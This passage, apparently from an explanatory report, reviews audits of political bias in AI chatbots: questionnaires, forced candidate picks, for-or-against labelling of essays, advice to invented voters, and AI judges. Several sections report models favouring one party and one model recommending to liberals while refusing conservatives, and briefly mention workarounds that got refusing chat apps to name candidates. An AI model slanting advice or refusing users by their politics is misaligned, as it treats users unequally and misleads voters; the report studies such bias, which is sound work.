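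The choice of articles made agreement easier. The researchers picked 50 that covered the whole range of political lean, so 20 were strongly partisan by GPT-4o's ratings and only ten were near the centre. Raters can agree very well about strongly partisan articles and still disagree about mild ones, and many of an assistant's answers are probably mild.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no assistant can be completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone accepts. Staying silent doesn't help, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. The technical obstacles are that people with political views produce the training data, and that a model's answers vary, so even a model that is neutral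 on average will give some slanted answers.

They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling an answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users and topics alike, reflecting each user's own politics, and publishing the system's biases. The last is to have many assistants with different leanings, so that users can choose among them.

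People can often agree on which of two answers is more neutral without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would be. An answer on the school budget that leaves out one party's main argument is less neutral than one that includes it, whether the standard is the midpoint, equal treatment or the evidence. This weakens the objection that approximate neutrality makes little sense if there is no neutral point to approximate.

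But the eight methods sometimes rank assistants differently. An assistant that gives Democrats left-leaning answers and Republicans right-leaning ones scores well on reflecting users' politics but poorly on treating users alike. A developer could therefore make an assistant more neutral by one method and less neutral by another, and would have to choose between the two methods.

Another reply is that, although it may be impossible to be neutral in every respect at once, an assistant can still meet a stated standard, such as writing equally good essays for both sides of the school debate. Silence might help the stronger side and still be equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues themselves mention a narrower kind of neutrality that may be possible for people who accept the values behind it. If an auditor has published the standard, a critic can still reject those values but can't fault the auditor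 for hiding them.

Fisher and colleagues' own test of four models, all now outdated, depends on such a choice. They wrote 48 questions from the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that an assistant should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of them, which counted against it, though the same behaviour counted as a success on contested political questions. The researchers call these target behaviours "subjective", and someone who thinks that some of the declared rights are still open to debate would credit Claude for presenting several viewpoints on them.

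## What do audits find when no one is asked whether an answer is biased?

An auditor can record facts such as which option a model picks, which candidate it names, or whether its essay supports a proposal, without asking anyone whether the answers look fair. Party loyalty can't distort this record unless someone has to interpret the text. The auditor still has to choose the questions and decide what result would be neutral.

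### Political questionnaires

In the oldest approach, researchers give a model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two coordinates, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Because no one rates the answers, the politics of the person running the test don't affect the score.

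Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, and found that ten had pressed the models to pick one of its four answers. They then gave the test to ten models, all long outdated, without that pressure. Four never picked an answer, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 failed answers that the researchers read, 63 argued both sides. An auditor might welcome such answers, but the test can't score them because it has no neutral option.

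Putting more pressure on the models had unpredictable effects. When the researchers added that they would lose their job unless the model complied, the Llama 2 models stopped complying, while one version of GPT-3.5 complied more.

The researchers also reworded the question before each statement, but not the statement itself. A Mistral model scored −3.6 on the economic axis when they asked for its "perspective" and −6.0 when they asked how it "perceives" the statements. Each of the two models in this experiment had placements further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's own map for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording.

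The models' positions on the map changed with the wording, but all ten wordings put both models in the left-libertarian quarter. That might be enough to say that a model leans left, but not that it leans further left than another.

Researchers have kept using the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many questionnaires, but acknowledges that fixed answer choices miss much of what a model would write freely. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models questions from two American survey programmes without assigning them a role, and most leaned left or centre-left. This agreement is some evidence of a real lean, but it could also reflect errors caused by the questionnaires' shared multiple-choice format.

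*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead of a quiz. In one of its 20 scenarios, the model's city declares itself a sanctuary for migrants and a friend says "We must protect our neighbors". Each scenario has four stages, which put growing pressure on the model to take a stand. Three AI judges scored the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which could be due to chance.

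These scores depend heavily on where zero is set. The judges gave +15.5 to a control text that was meant to be balanced. If that text marks the centre, the seven models still lean left, but only by 9 to 23 points, and Grok is 23 points to the right, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a single control text is weak evidence for where the centre is. The scores also remained sensitive to rewording, and became more so in the later stages.

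### Naming a candidate

On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with web search, whom to vote for in races for Congress and governor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the prompt contained only the name of the race and an instruction to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding".

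IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) also reports in its headline that OpenAI's model picked Democrats in 97%. 林 (2026) went through Convovo's published data for a Taiwanese news site and explains in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that both percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. Convovo asked each model about each of 479 races three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

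| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |

GPT named the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named the Republican in 66% of all its answers. Both tilts are still very large, and the two models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races.

Convovo's researchers counted names instead of using bias ratings. They had to interpret a few unclear answers by hand, but otherwise a Democrat and a Republican would get the same totals. Bot Mutiny mentions a report that Elon Musk had given more than $445 million to support Republicans in these midterms, but such publicity can't change the count.

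The models chose between the same candidates and favored opposite parties, so candidate quality can't explain both sets of picks. The models weren't following local opinion either. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

But the percentages, like the raters' scores for o3, don't measure how strongly a model favours a side. A model that slightly favoured the Democrat in every race would name Democrats 100% of the time if forced to choose.

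Convovo used the API, an interface for developers, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation. OpenAI objects that this "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. Convovo's own results support the objection, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. Outright recommendations were also very rare in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of real ChatGPT accounts.

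The study is evidence about the model underlying ChatGPT, which other companies can build into their products, but not evidence that ChatGPT itself tells people to vote for Democrats. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the two apps to answer, and their picks largely matched the earlier ones. He also argues that the lean could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which candidate has the best position on an issue. That is plausible, but an auditor would have to ask those questions to find out.

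Testing through the API doesn't isolate the model, either. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. Web search also seems to affect the results a great deal. In a follow-up, Convovo switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. In a smaller trial of 30 races, GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican.

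Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in the model itself and that Grok's comes from its searches. He may be right about Grok, whose search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. But the follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show that the lack of search caused the refusals. The sources Grok uses may also depend on the question. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races, and report that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*.

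### Arguing for or against a proposal

People rarely tell a chatbot to name one candidate, but they often ask it to write something. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from such requests. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million real users' chatbot prompts. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative form ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). Combining each template with each form of every issue gives 2.49 million test prompts.

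A language model then labels each reply as only for the issue, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, only against it, or a refusal. This judgment is narrower than calling a text biased because, like Haider and colleagues' ratings of partisan lean, it doesn't require deciding what a fair text would contain. When two members of Röttger's team labelled 500 replies, they disagreed on 14. The model they chose to label the rest sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never labelled a reply in favour of the issue as one against it.

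Partisans could still disagree about these labels, as they did about the references to Israel in the Beirut study. Röttger and colleagues didn't compare labellers with opposing politics. Most disputes would probably be about whether to label an answer "neutral" or "mostly for".

The study tested eight models from late 2024 on 212 neutrally worded issues. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 180 issues. On 111 of those 180, the stance was for or against. Some of these stances are appropriate, since 25 of the 212 issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as white supremacy.

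To test whether the models' consistent stances amounted to a partisan lean, Röttger and colleagues compared them with voters' views on 20 issues from iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer policy questions. They scored voters and models on each issue from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 from those of Democratic voters and 0.8 from those of Republican voters.

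The models were closer to Democrats but didn't always agree with them. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. But this comparison treats one model's texts like a population of voters. A single Democrat who opposed the death penalty in everything she wrote would score −1, even if her opposition was mild.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method in Sweden before its September 2026 election. Paul Röttger, the lead author of both earlier studies, was on the team, so the three studies are not fully independent. The team combined 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings, and collected 148,302 texts from six models, of which 146,350 were usable. Most proposals came from online guides that match voters with parties. The guides also supplied the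 positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 proposals, on a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree).

The researchers averaged each model's labels on the same scale, then calculated how far it was from each party:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position| over the 97 proposals

The table shows four of the parties, from left to right. A lower number means the model is closer to the party.

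| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to every model, but no difference between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as good news about neutrality.

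The distances are hard to interpret because the party scale has no zero, so every party is at least one point from neutral on every proposal. A model that wrote a balanced text every time would score 0 throughout. Its distance from each party would be between 1 and 2, and it would be closest to the party with the fewest strong positions. GPT came fairly close to this, writing mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its closest party may simply be one with mild positions.

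The "neutral" prompts weren't entirely neutral because they stated the proposal. One example in the paper asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model argued mainly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first is a progressive demand and the second a conservative one. The models seem to have partly just followed the prompt, much as some people agree with whatever statement a survey gives them.

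Comparisons between models are less affected by this because all six received the same prompts. Grok was to the right of the others on both the third legal gender (−0.46) and its repeal (+1.92). It also scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, where the others averaged −0.03. A Gemini model assigned all these labels, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking them against human coders' labels.

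The number of parties in a country also affects an audit's conclusion. In the United States, any model that isn't exactly halfway between Democrats and Republicans is closer to one of them. Sweden has several parties near the centre, so similar texts could look partisan in the United States and moderate in Sweden.

### Advice for invented voters

In *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models*, a talk at the University of Miami, Zilinsky (2026) argues against treating a chatbot as a survey respondent because it has "neither opinions nor voting rights". Zilinsky instead describes a voter to the model, asks whether that voter should choose a Democrat or a Republican, and compares the advice with the description.

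For some voters the right advice is fairly clear. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* describes a test with six such voters, including one who is "socially and economically liberal" and one who typically agrees with Republicans. Zilinsky gave each description to 12 models 20 times, naming the Democrats first in half of the trials and the Republicans first in the other half. The models could answer only "Democrat", "Republican" or that they couldn't assist. They declined in 51% of the 1,440 answers, and all 700 recommendations matched the voter's side.

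That perfect score doesn't count refusals. Gemini 3 Flash made ten recommendations in 120 answers, all for Democrats. An assistant that advises liberals and turns conservatives away is slanted even if its advice is always correct. The evidence against Gemini is thin, because all ten recommendations could have come from one prompt repeated at a setting that minimises randomness. Across all 12 models, the refusal rate was 6% for voters who called themselves liberal on everything and 11% for those who called themselves conservative on everything.

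Voters who fit neither party offer a better test of slant. Zilinsky included some who were economically conservative but socially liberal, or who agreed with each party some of the time. The models recommended Democrats to this group in 42% of answers and Republicans in 34%. For voters who disagreed with both parties or felt politically homeless, the models recommended Democrats in 27.9% of answers and Republicans in 15.1%. Eight of the 12 models had a statistically significant lean with this second group. Six favoured Democrats, while the models from xAI and DeepSeek tended to favour Republicans.

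Equal numbers are a reasonable standard for someone who rejects both parties, since the description gives no reason to prefer either. They are harder to justify for the economic conservative with liberal social views, because the right advice depends on which issues she cares about more, and she hasn't said.

Real voters may also ask for more specific advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California Democrat who uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. His state had 61 candidates for governor, so a recommendation to vote for a Democrat wouldn't have helped him much. A realistic audit would have to check whether Claude described the candidates' positions accurately and matched them to his values as carefully as it would for a Republican.

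### What the results still assume

The hostile media effect can't have produced the questionnaire scores, Convovo's counts or the one-word voting advice, because nobody judged whether a text was fair. The for-or-against labels are less exposed to it than bias ratings are, but a person or model still has to read the text. In every case, the auditor chooses what result counts as neutral, and that choice partly replaces a rater's sense of fairness.

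| Method | What replaces the bias rating | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | A scoring formula | The centre of the test's map |
| Convovo's forced choice | A count of named candidates | An even split between the parties |
| IssueBench | Labels for or against an issue | Equal distance from each party's voters |
| Swedish writing tasks | Labels for or against a proposal | No party clearly closer than the others |
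| Advice for invented voters | A match between voter and party | Equal treatment of mirrored voters, and an even split for the rest |

The choice of issues can determine an audit's result. Röttger and colleagues' comparison with American voters covers only the 20 issues shared by IssueBench and iSideWith, which they say may not represent American politics as a whole. If a model is liberal on marriage and conservative on crime, an auditor could shift its average either way by adding questions about one of them.

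Results for Grok vary widely between audits. American raters placed xAI's models on the left in 2025, and Grok 4.3 often gave exclusively left-leaning answers in the *Washington Post*'s 2026 audit. In Sweden, Grok 4.3 was to the right of the other five models on migration, crime and gender. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in most of Convovo's races. The change of version might explain the Convovo result, but not the difference between the two audits of Grok 4.3. Both of those audits can be right, because a model can be to the right of its rivals and still give many left-leaning answers.

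Models also change faster than researchers publish. *Hey AI, who should I vote for this year?* (Abazorius, 2026) describes an MIT dashboard that tracked chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded exact model identifiers and collection dates because a name such as "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to a different model a few months later.

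## Do AI judges avoid the errors of human raters?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or labels an answer using a written rubric, which defines what each score means. It can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers in a day. Several of the audits described so far used AI judges. The Princeton researchers used two to score ChatGPT's election answers, and the IssueBench and Swedish teams each used one to label texts as for or against a proposal.

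An AI judge has no party, so the hostile effect drops out of the simple rating equation:

judge's score = s + c + error

For an AI judge, s is still the answer's slant, but c now comes from the judge's reference point. Developers train models on human writing and then on people's ratings of replies, and either could shift that reference point away from neutral. Averaging a thousand runs won't remove c, because it is the same in every run.

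There is some reason to expect AI judges to be politically biased. Developers use reward models, a kind of AI judge, to score a model's replies during training. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, cite research in which some reward models favoured left-leaning content, even after training only on statements verified as true.

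### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative question claims that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

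The judge was GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. It looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several views are legitimate
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The judge then gave each answer an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for its two GPT-5 models than for their predecessors. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, while answers to charged questions showed a moderate amount, mostly of the second, third and fourth kinds on the list.

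None of these scores shows which way a model leans. A model that flatters angry liberals and angry conservatives equally could get the same score as one that always leans left. The scale also lacks a clear baseline, since even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0. Without the exact scores of those answers, readers can't tell how far GPT-5 is from OpenAI's own idea of a good answer.

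OpenAI did find that charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones. The models may be more likely to go along with liberals, but the questions aren't equivalent. The charged liberal question on immigration mentions racism and dying children, and may be more provocative than the conservative one about an invasion.

The company also ran the judge on a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, a rate just under 0.01% of all responses could mean that nearly 1% of the political ones were biased.

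### Anthropic's evaluation

In November 2025, Anthropic published its own test, which uses pairs of mirrored prompts. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that it weakens healthcare. A Claude model compared the two responses for even-handedness, meaning equal depth, engagement and quality, and checked whether each response acknowledged opposing perspectives or refused the request. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company conceded that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

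Anthropic rated its latest model level with or ahead of its competitors in results covered by Fortune (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, two Claude models on 95% and 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The Claude judge scored two rivals slightly above the Claude models, which is evidence against crude favouritism.

Grok's score is surprising because American raters had judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models a few months earlier. The results may differ because many of the raters' questions asked the models to take a side, and mirrored prompts don't measure slant in the opinions a model gives as its own.

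Even-handedness also doesn't require presenting both sides in each answer. eWeek reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 28% of responses, while *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* gives 35%. When users asked for a one-sided argument, it apparently usually wrote one, whichever side they wanted.

The same article reports that the Claude judge agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of cases and with another Claude model, Opus 4.1, on 94%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two judges that each call 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% by chance alone.

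The cases where the judges disagreed are more informative. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a rerun of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the judge instead of Claude. The two judges' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the responses and found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs that the Claude judge failed. In some of these pairs, one response just called the issue complex and never did what the user had asked. In others, one side's essay had clearly better arguments and evidence.

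The two judges had the same written rubric but applied different standards of fairness, much as Vallone and colleagues thought partisans might. Part of the gap may be technical, because Claude's scores came from the probabilities it assigned to each possible grade, while GPT-5 could only write out a grade. Anthropic therefore couldn't give them exactly the same threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. With most models this close to the top, the test can still identify a model like Llama 4, but it provides little evidence of which of the others is more neutral.

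### Judges reading the news

News articles are convenient for testing AI judges because media-monitoring groups have already rated the outlets. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 articles from late 2025. Each model rated each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), for about 27,000 judgments. The researchers compared these judgments with labels from Ground News, a website that averages the ratings of three monitoring groups.

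On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than Ground News did. Of the 26 models, 24 erred in that direction, including Grok 4 (−0.38), Claude 4 Sonnet (−0.45) and GPT-5 (−0.33). Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the models often call neutral articles left-leaning. But the 0.26 is an average over all the articles, and the models labeled 48% of the centrist ones correctly.

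Rating articles too close to the center explains only a little of the shift. The sample leaned slightly to the right, so a judge that called every article centrist would have rated them 0.09 points too far left on average.

In the paper, the models correctly identified far-left articles 19.2% of the time and far-right ones only about 2% of the time. The first figure comes from 26 models reading three articles (78 judgments), and the second from the models reading 28 articles (728 judgments). Both percentages work out to 15 correct answers. Three articles are far too few to establish how well AI judges recognise far-left content.

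Ground News also labels outlets rather than individual articles. A far-right website's report on a storm counts as a far-right article, and a judge that calls it neutral is marked wrong. So the 2% may partly reflect how often far-right outlets publish ordinary news. The labels may also explain the overall leftward shift, if the monitoring groups placed the centre too far left and the models classified the articles correctly.

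Nearly all of these models gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. If they behaved like left-wing partisans, the hostile media effect would make neutral articles look right-leaning to them, but they erred toward rating such articles as left-leaning. Sakhawat and colleagues also found almost no relation (r = .065) between a model's economic views and its errors on economic news. They take this to suggest that a model's politics and its judging are largely separate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because every model's average was left of centre on the Political Compass's economic scale, so the study can't show how right-wing judges would behave.

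### Naming the author

People judge a text partly by its source, and so do language models. Germani and Spitale, at the University of Zurich, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics and then rate how much they agreed with each one. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a source such as "a person from China" or another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

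When no source was given, the four models' average agreement with the statements, which they had written themselves, was above 90%. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* treats this as evidence that there is no war of ideologies between AI models. But judges that approve of nearly every statement will look unanimous, and the figure doesn't measure how often the models agreed with each other about slant.

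The results with named sources are more useful. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should support Beijing's position. Across the international relations topics, attributing statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 24 points and Grok 2's by about 14, compared with giving no source. The drop was under five points for the OpenAI and Mistral models.

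Park and Kim (2025) come closer to an audit of slant in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*. They had models label thousands of news articles as left, centre or right, first with no source and then under the names of nine outlets, such as *The Guardian*, the BBC and Breitbart. The labels moved toward the outlet's reputation in all six main models, although GPT-4.1's moved less. Articles without a strong slant were the most affected. Even invented outlet names shifted the labels in most cases. Invented names that sounded right-leaning moved one model's average label by 0.36 points on a scale from −1 to +1.

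When Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz put Fox News and CNN logos on news items, the effect depended on the reader's politics. A source's name affects an AI judge's ratings the same way whoever runs the audit, so the error appears in c and comparing Democrats with Republicans won't reveal it. An auditor can remove most of the risk by hiding the source, as AlphaGalileo also advises first, though the judge may still recognise its own style or another model's.

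The order and labels of the options can also change a model's ratings, as *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found in five experiments with older models. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't fix the problem. In a pairwise comparison, the auditor should therefore run every pair in both orders.

### One set of answers, several verdicts

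The rubric can matter more than the judge. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* re-examines the *Washington Post*'s 2026 audit, in which GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 80% of the time. The *Post* had limited answers to 30 words. Removing that limit lowered the share to 62%, and removing the rest of the *Post*'s instructions lowered it to 34%. The share fell further, to 15.8%, without questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the position assigned to their side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

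The author then had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 score the answers again with two stricter rubrics.

| What the judges counted | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Answers with any preference for the left's arguments | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Answers left of centre overall | 67.4% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 looks fairly balanced in the first row and left-leaning in the other two. All three rubrics are reasonable. An answer that presents both sides and then recommends the left's policy isn't one-sided, but it isn't neutral either. Claude looks more balanced than GPT-5.5 in every row, so changing the rubric changes the percentages but not the ranking.

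The author checked the judges more carefully than most auditors do. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 178 of the *Post*'s 180 labels, and the two judges gave the same label to all 95 answers they compared, excluding the dropped questions. On answers with no word limit, Claude Fable 5 was more lenient, sometimes counting a brief mention of the right's arguments as presenting both sides. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a third company's model, reviewed these disagreements and agreed with GPT about 90% of the time. The author also checked some answers by hand, but one person's checks can't show whether Republicans would have agreed.

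The ranking can also change in longer conversations. Vetto tested neutrality in simulated conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with a panel of four AI judges. Grok 4.3 passed most often, at 72%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30%. In the *Post*'s audit of short answers, Gemini had been the most balanced. Perhaps it starts out neutral but becomes less so when a user keeps pushing, or the panel's rubrics may measure something different from the *Post*'s audit. Vetto also warns that its judges may have political biases.

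### When the judge and the public disagree

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see another model's answer as biased.

Models seem able to predict how partisan readers will react, but only crudely. Feroz and Kunst, whose edited MSNBC headlines appeared earlier, had six OpenAI models play the part of their participants. When the edits only replaced charged words with milder ones, all six models predicted that conservatives would respond, but real conservatives didn't. With the more thorough edits, the models mostly got the direction of the effects right but exaggerated some of them. Three predicted that liberals would react badly, but the real liberals' average ratings showed no such reaction. All six also wrongly predicted that the edits would work best on people who identified strongly with their political group.

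*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* found a similar exaggeration when models labelled the ideology of news articles. How positively an article discussed a topic affected the models' labels more than those of human experts, though further training on the task often reduced the difference. One of the labellers, a Llama model, had also measured the sentiment, so some of its exaggeration may come from making the same mistakes in both tasks.

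But predicting what readers will see differs from measuring slant, because a model that predicted readers perfectly would also reproduce their hostile media effect. Suppose an answer about photo ID has a slant of −0.3 relative to a stated standard. A panel of 60% Republicans and 40% Democrats rates it, with an h of 0.5 and a c of −0.2 from a shared reference point. An AI judge with a c of +0.3 rates the same answer.

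| | Slant | Reference point | Hostile effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| AI judge | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are 0.6 points apart, and each is wrong by 0.3. An auditor who sees only the two scores can't tell whether the judge, the panel or both are wrong. If the developer retrains the judge to match the panel's score of −0.6, the judge will still be wrong by 0.3.

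*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers a statistical way to make that kind of correction. It assumes that every answer has a hidden human preference score and estimates which features of an answer make the AI's score differ from it. This makes sense when the developer wants to know human opinion, such as which reply people find more helpful or how slanted they perceive an answer to be. But if the method were used to measure slant itself, the corrected scores would reproduce the panel's errors along with its insights.

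So Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's finding is good evidence against using AI judges as a cheap substitute for a survey of the public. It is much weaker evidence on whether a judge with a precise rubric can tell when an answer gives one side's arguments and leaves out the other's.

### Companies that grade themselves

In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies serious and thoughtful but compares them to students grading their own exams. (He discloses paid advisory work for Meta, whose Llama 4 did worst in Anthropic's test, and describes it as unrelated to this research.)

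Anthropic has the better reply of the two companies. It published its prompts and method, so anyone can replace Claude with another judge, and it reported GPT-5's results even where they disagreed with Claude's. It has also said that the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project are helping with a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. OpenAI published its definitions and a simplified version of its grading instructions, so others can criticise its test but can't repeat it exactly.

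Open code lets readers check the prompts and the arithmetic, but it doesn't reveal the judge's reference point, which comes from the model's training. Adding a second company's judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's, and in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit nearly all the models erred in the same direction.

Training on the test is a more serious problem. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. If it rewards a model for scoring well with an AI judge, the model will learn that judge's standard of neutrality, including any political tilt. A good score from the same judge afterwards shows that the training worked, but not that the answers are neutral. Anthropic likewise trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and then tests it for equal treatment. Companies should do this, but someone else should then test the result with new questions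 and a judge not used in the training.

### Testing the judge first

An auditor can test an AI judge much more thoroughly than a human panel, because the judge can score any number of texts without being affected by boredom or memory of the previous text.

One test of an AI judge is whether it can detect a slant deliberately written into an article. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025), seven small models wrote Democratic and Republican articles on 1,000 political topics and then picked the one they preferred, without being told which was which. Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the Democratic article 76% of the time and a model from Cohere 52%. Human annotators correctly identified the kind of slant in 75% of the articles they checked, so some of the slants were evidently hard to see.

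Preferring an article is different from rating its bias, and the models may have written better Democratic articles. An audit should instead have the judge score texts slanted to varying degrees, like those suggested earlier for human raters, and check that equal slants to the left and right change its scores by the same amount.

Swapping the parties, as in the earlier speaking-fees example, helps find the judge's reference point. If a judge gives −0.1 to the answer about the Republican senator and +0.7 to the same answer about the Democrat, s is −0.4 and c is +0.3. The unswapped score of −0.1 alone would have made the answer look almost neutral. This calculation assumes the judge reacts to what the answer says about the senator, not to the word "Republican" itself. Scoring a neutral answer in both versions would test this assumption, since the two scores should be the same.

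Using judges from several companies helps auditors spot outliers. In Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 placed articles 1.06 points too far left, about four times the average error, and any comparison with other judges would have revealed this. But averaging all 26 models would still have left a shift of about a quarter of a point. Before averaging, the auditor should measure each judge's c with planted and swapped texts, and subtract c if it is about the same on every topic. If a judge is off by 0.3 on immigration but accurate on taxes, the auditor needs a separate correction for each topic or a different judge.
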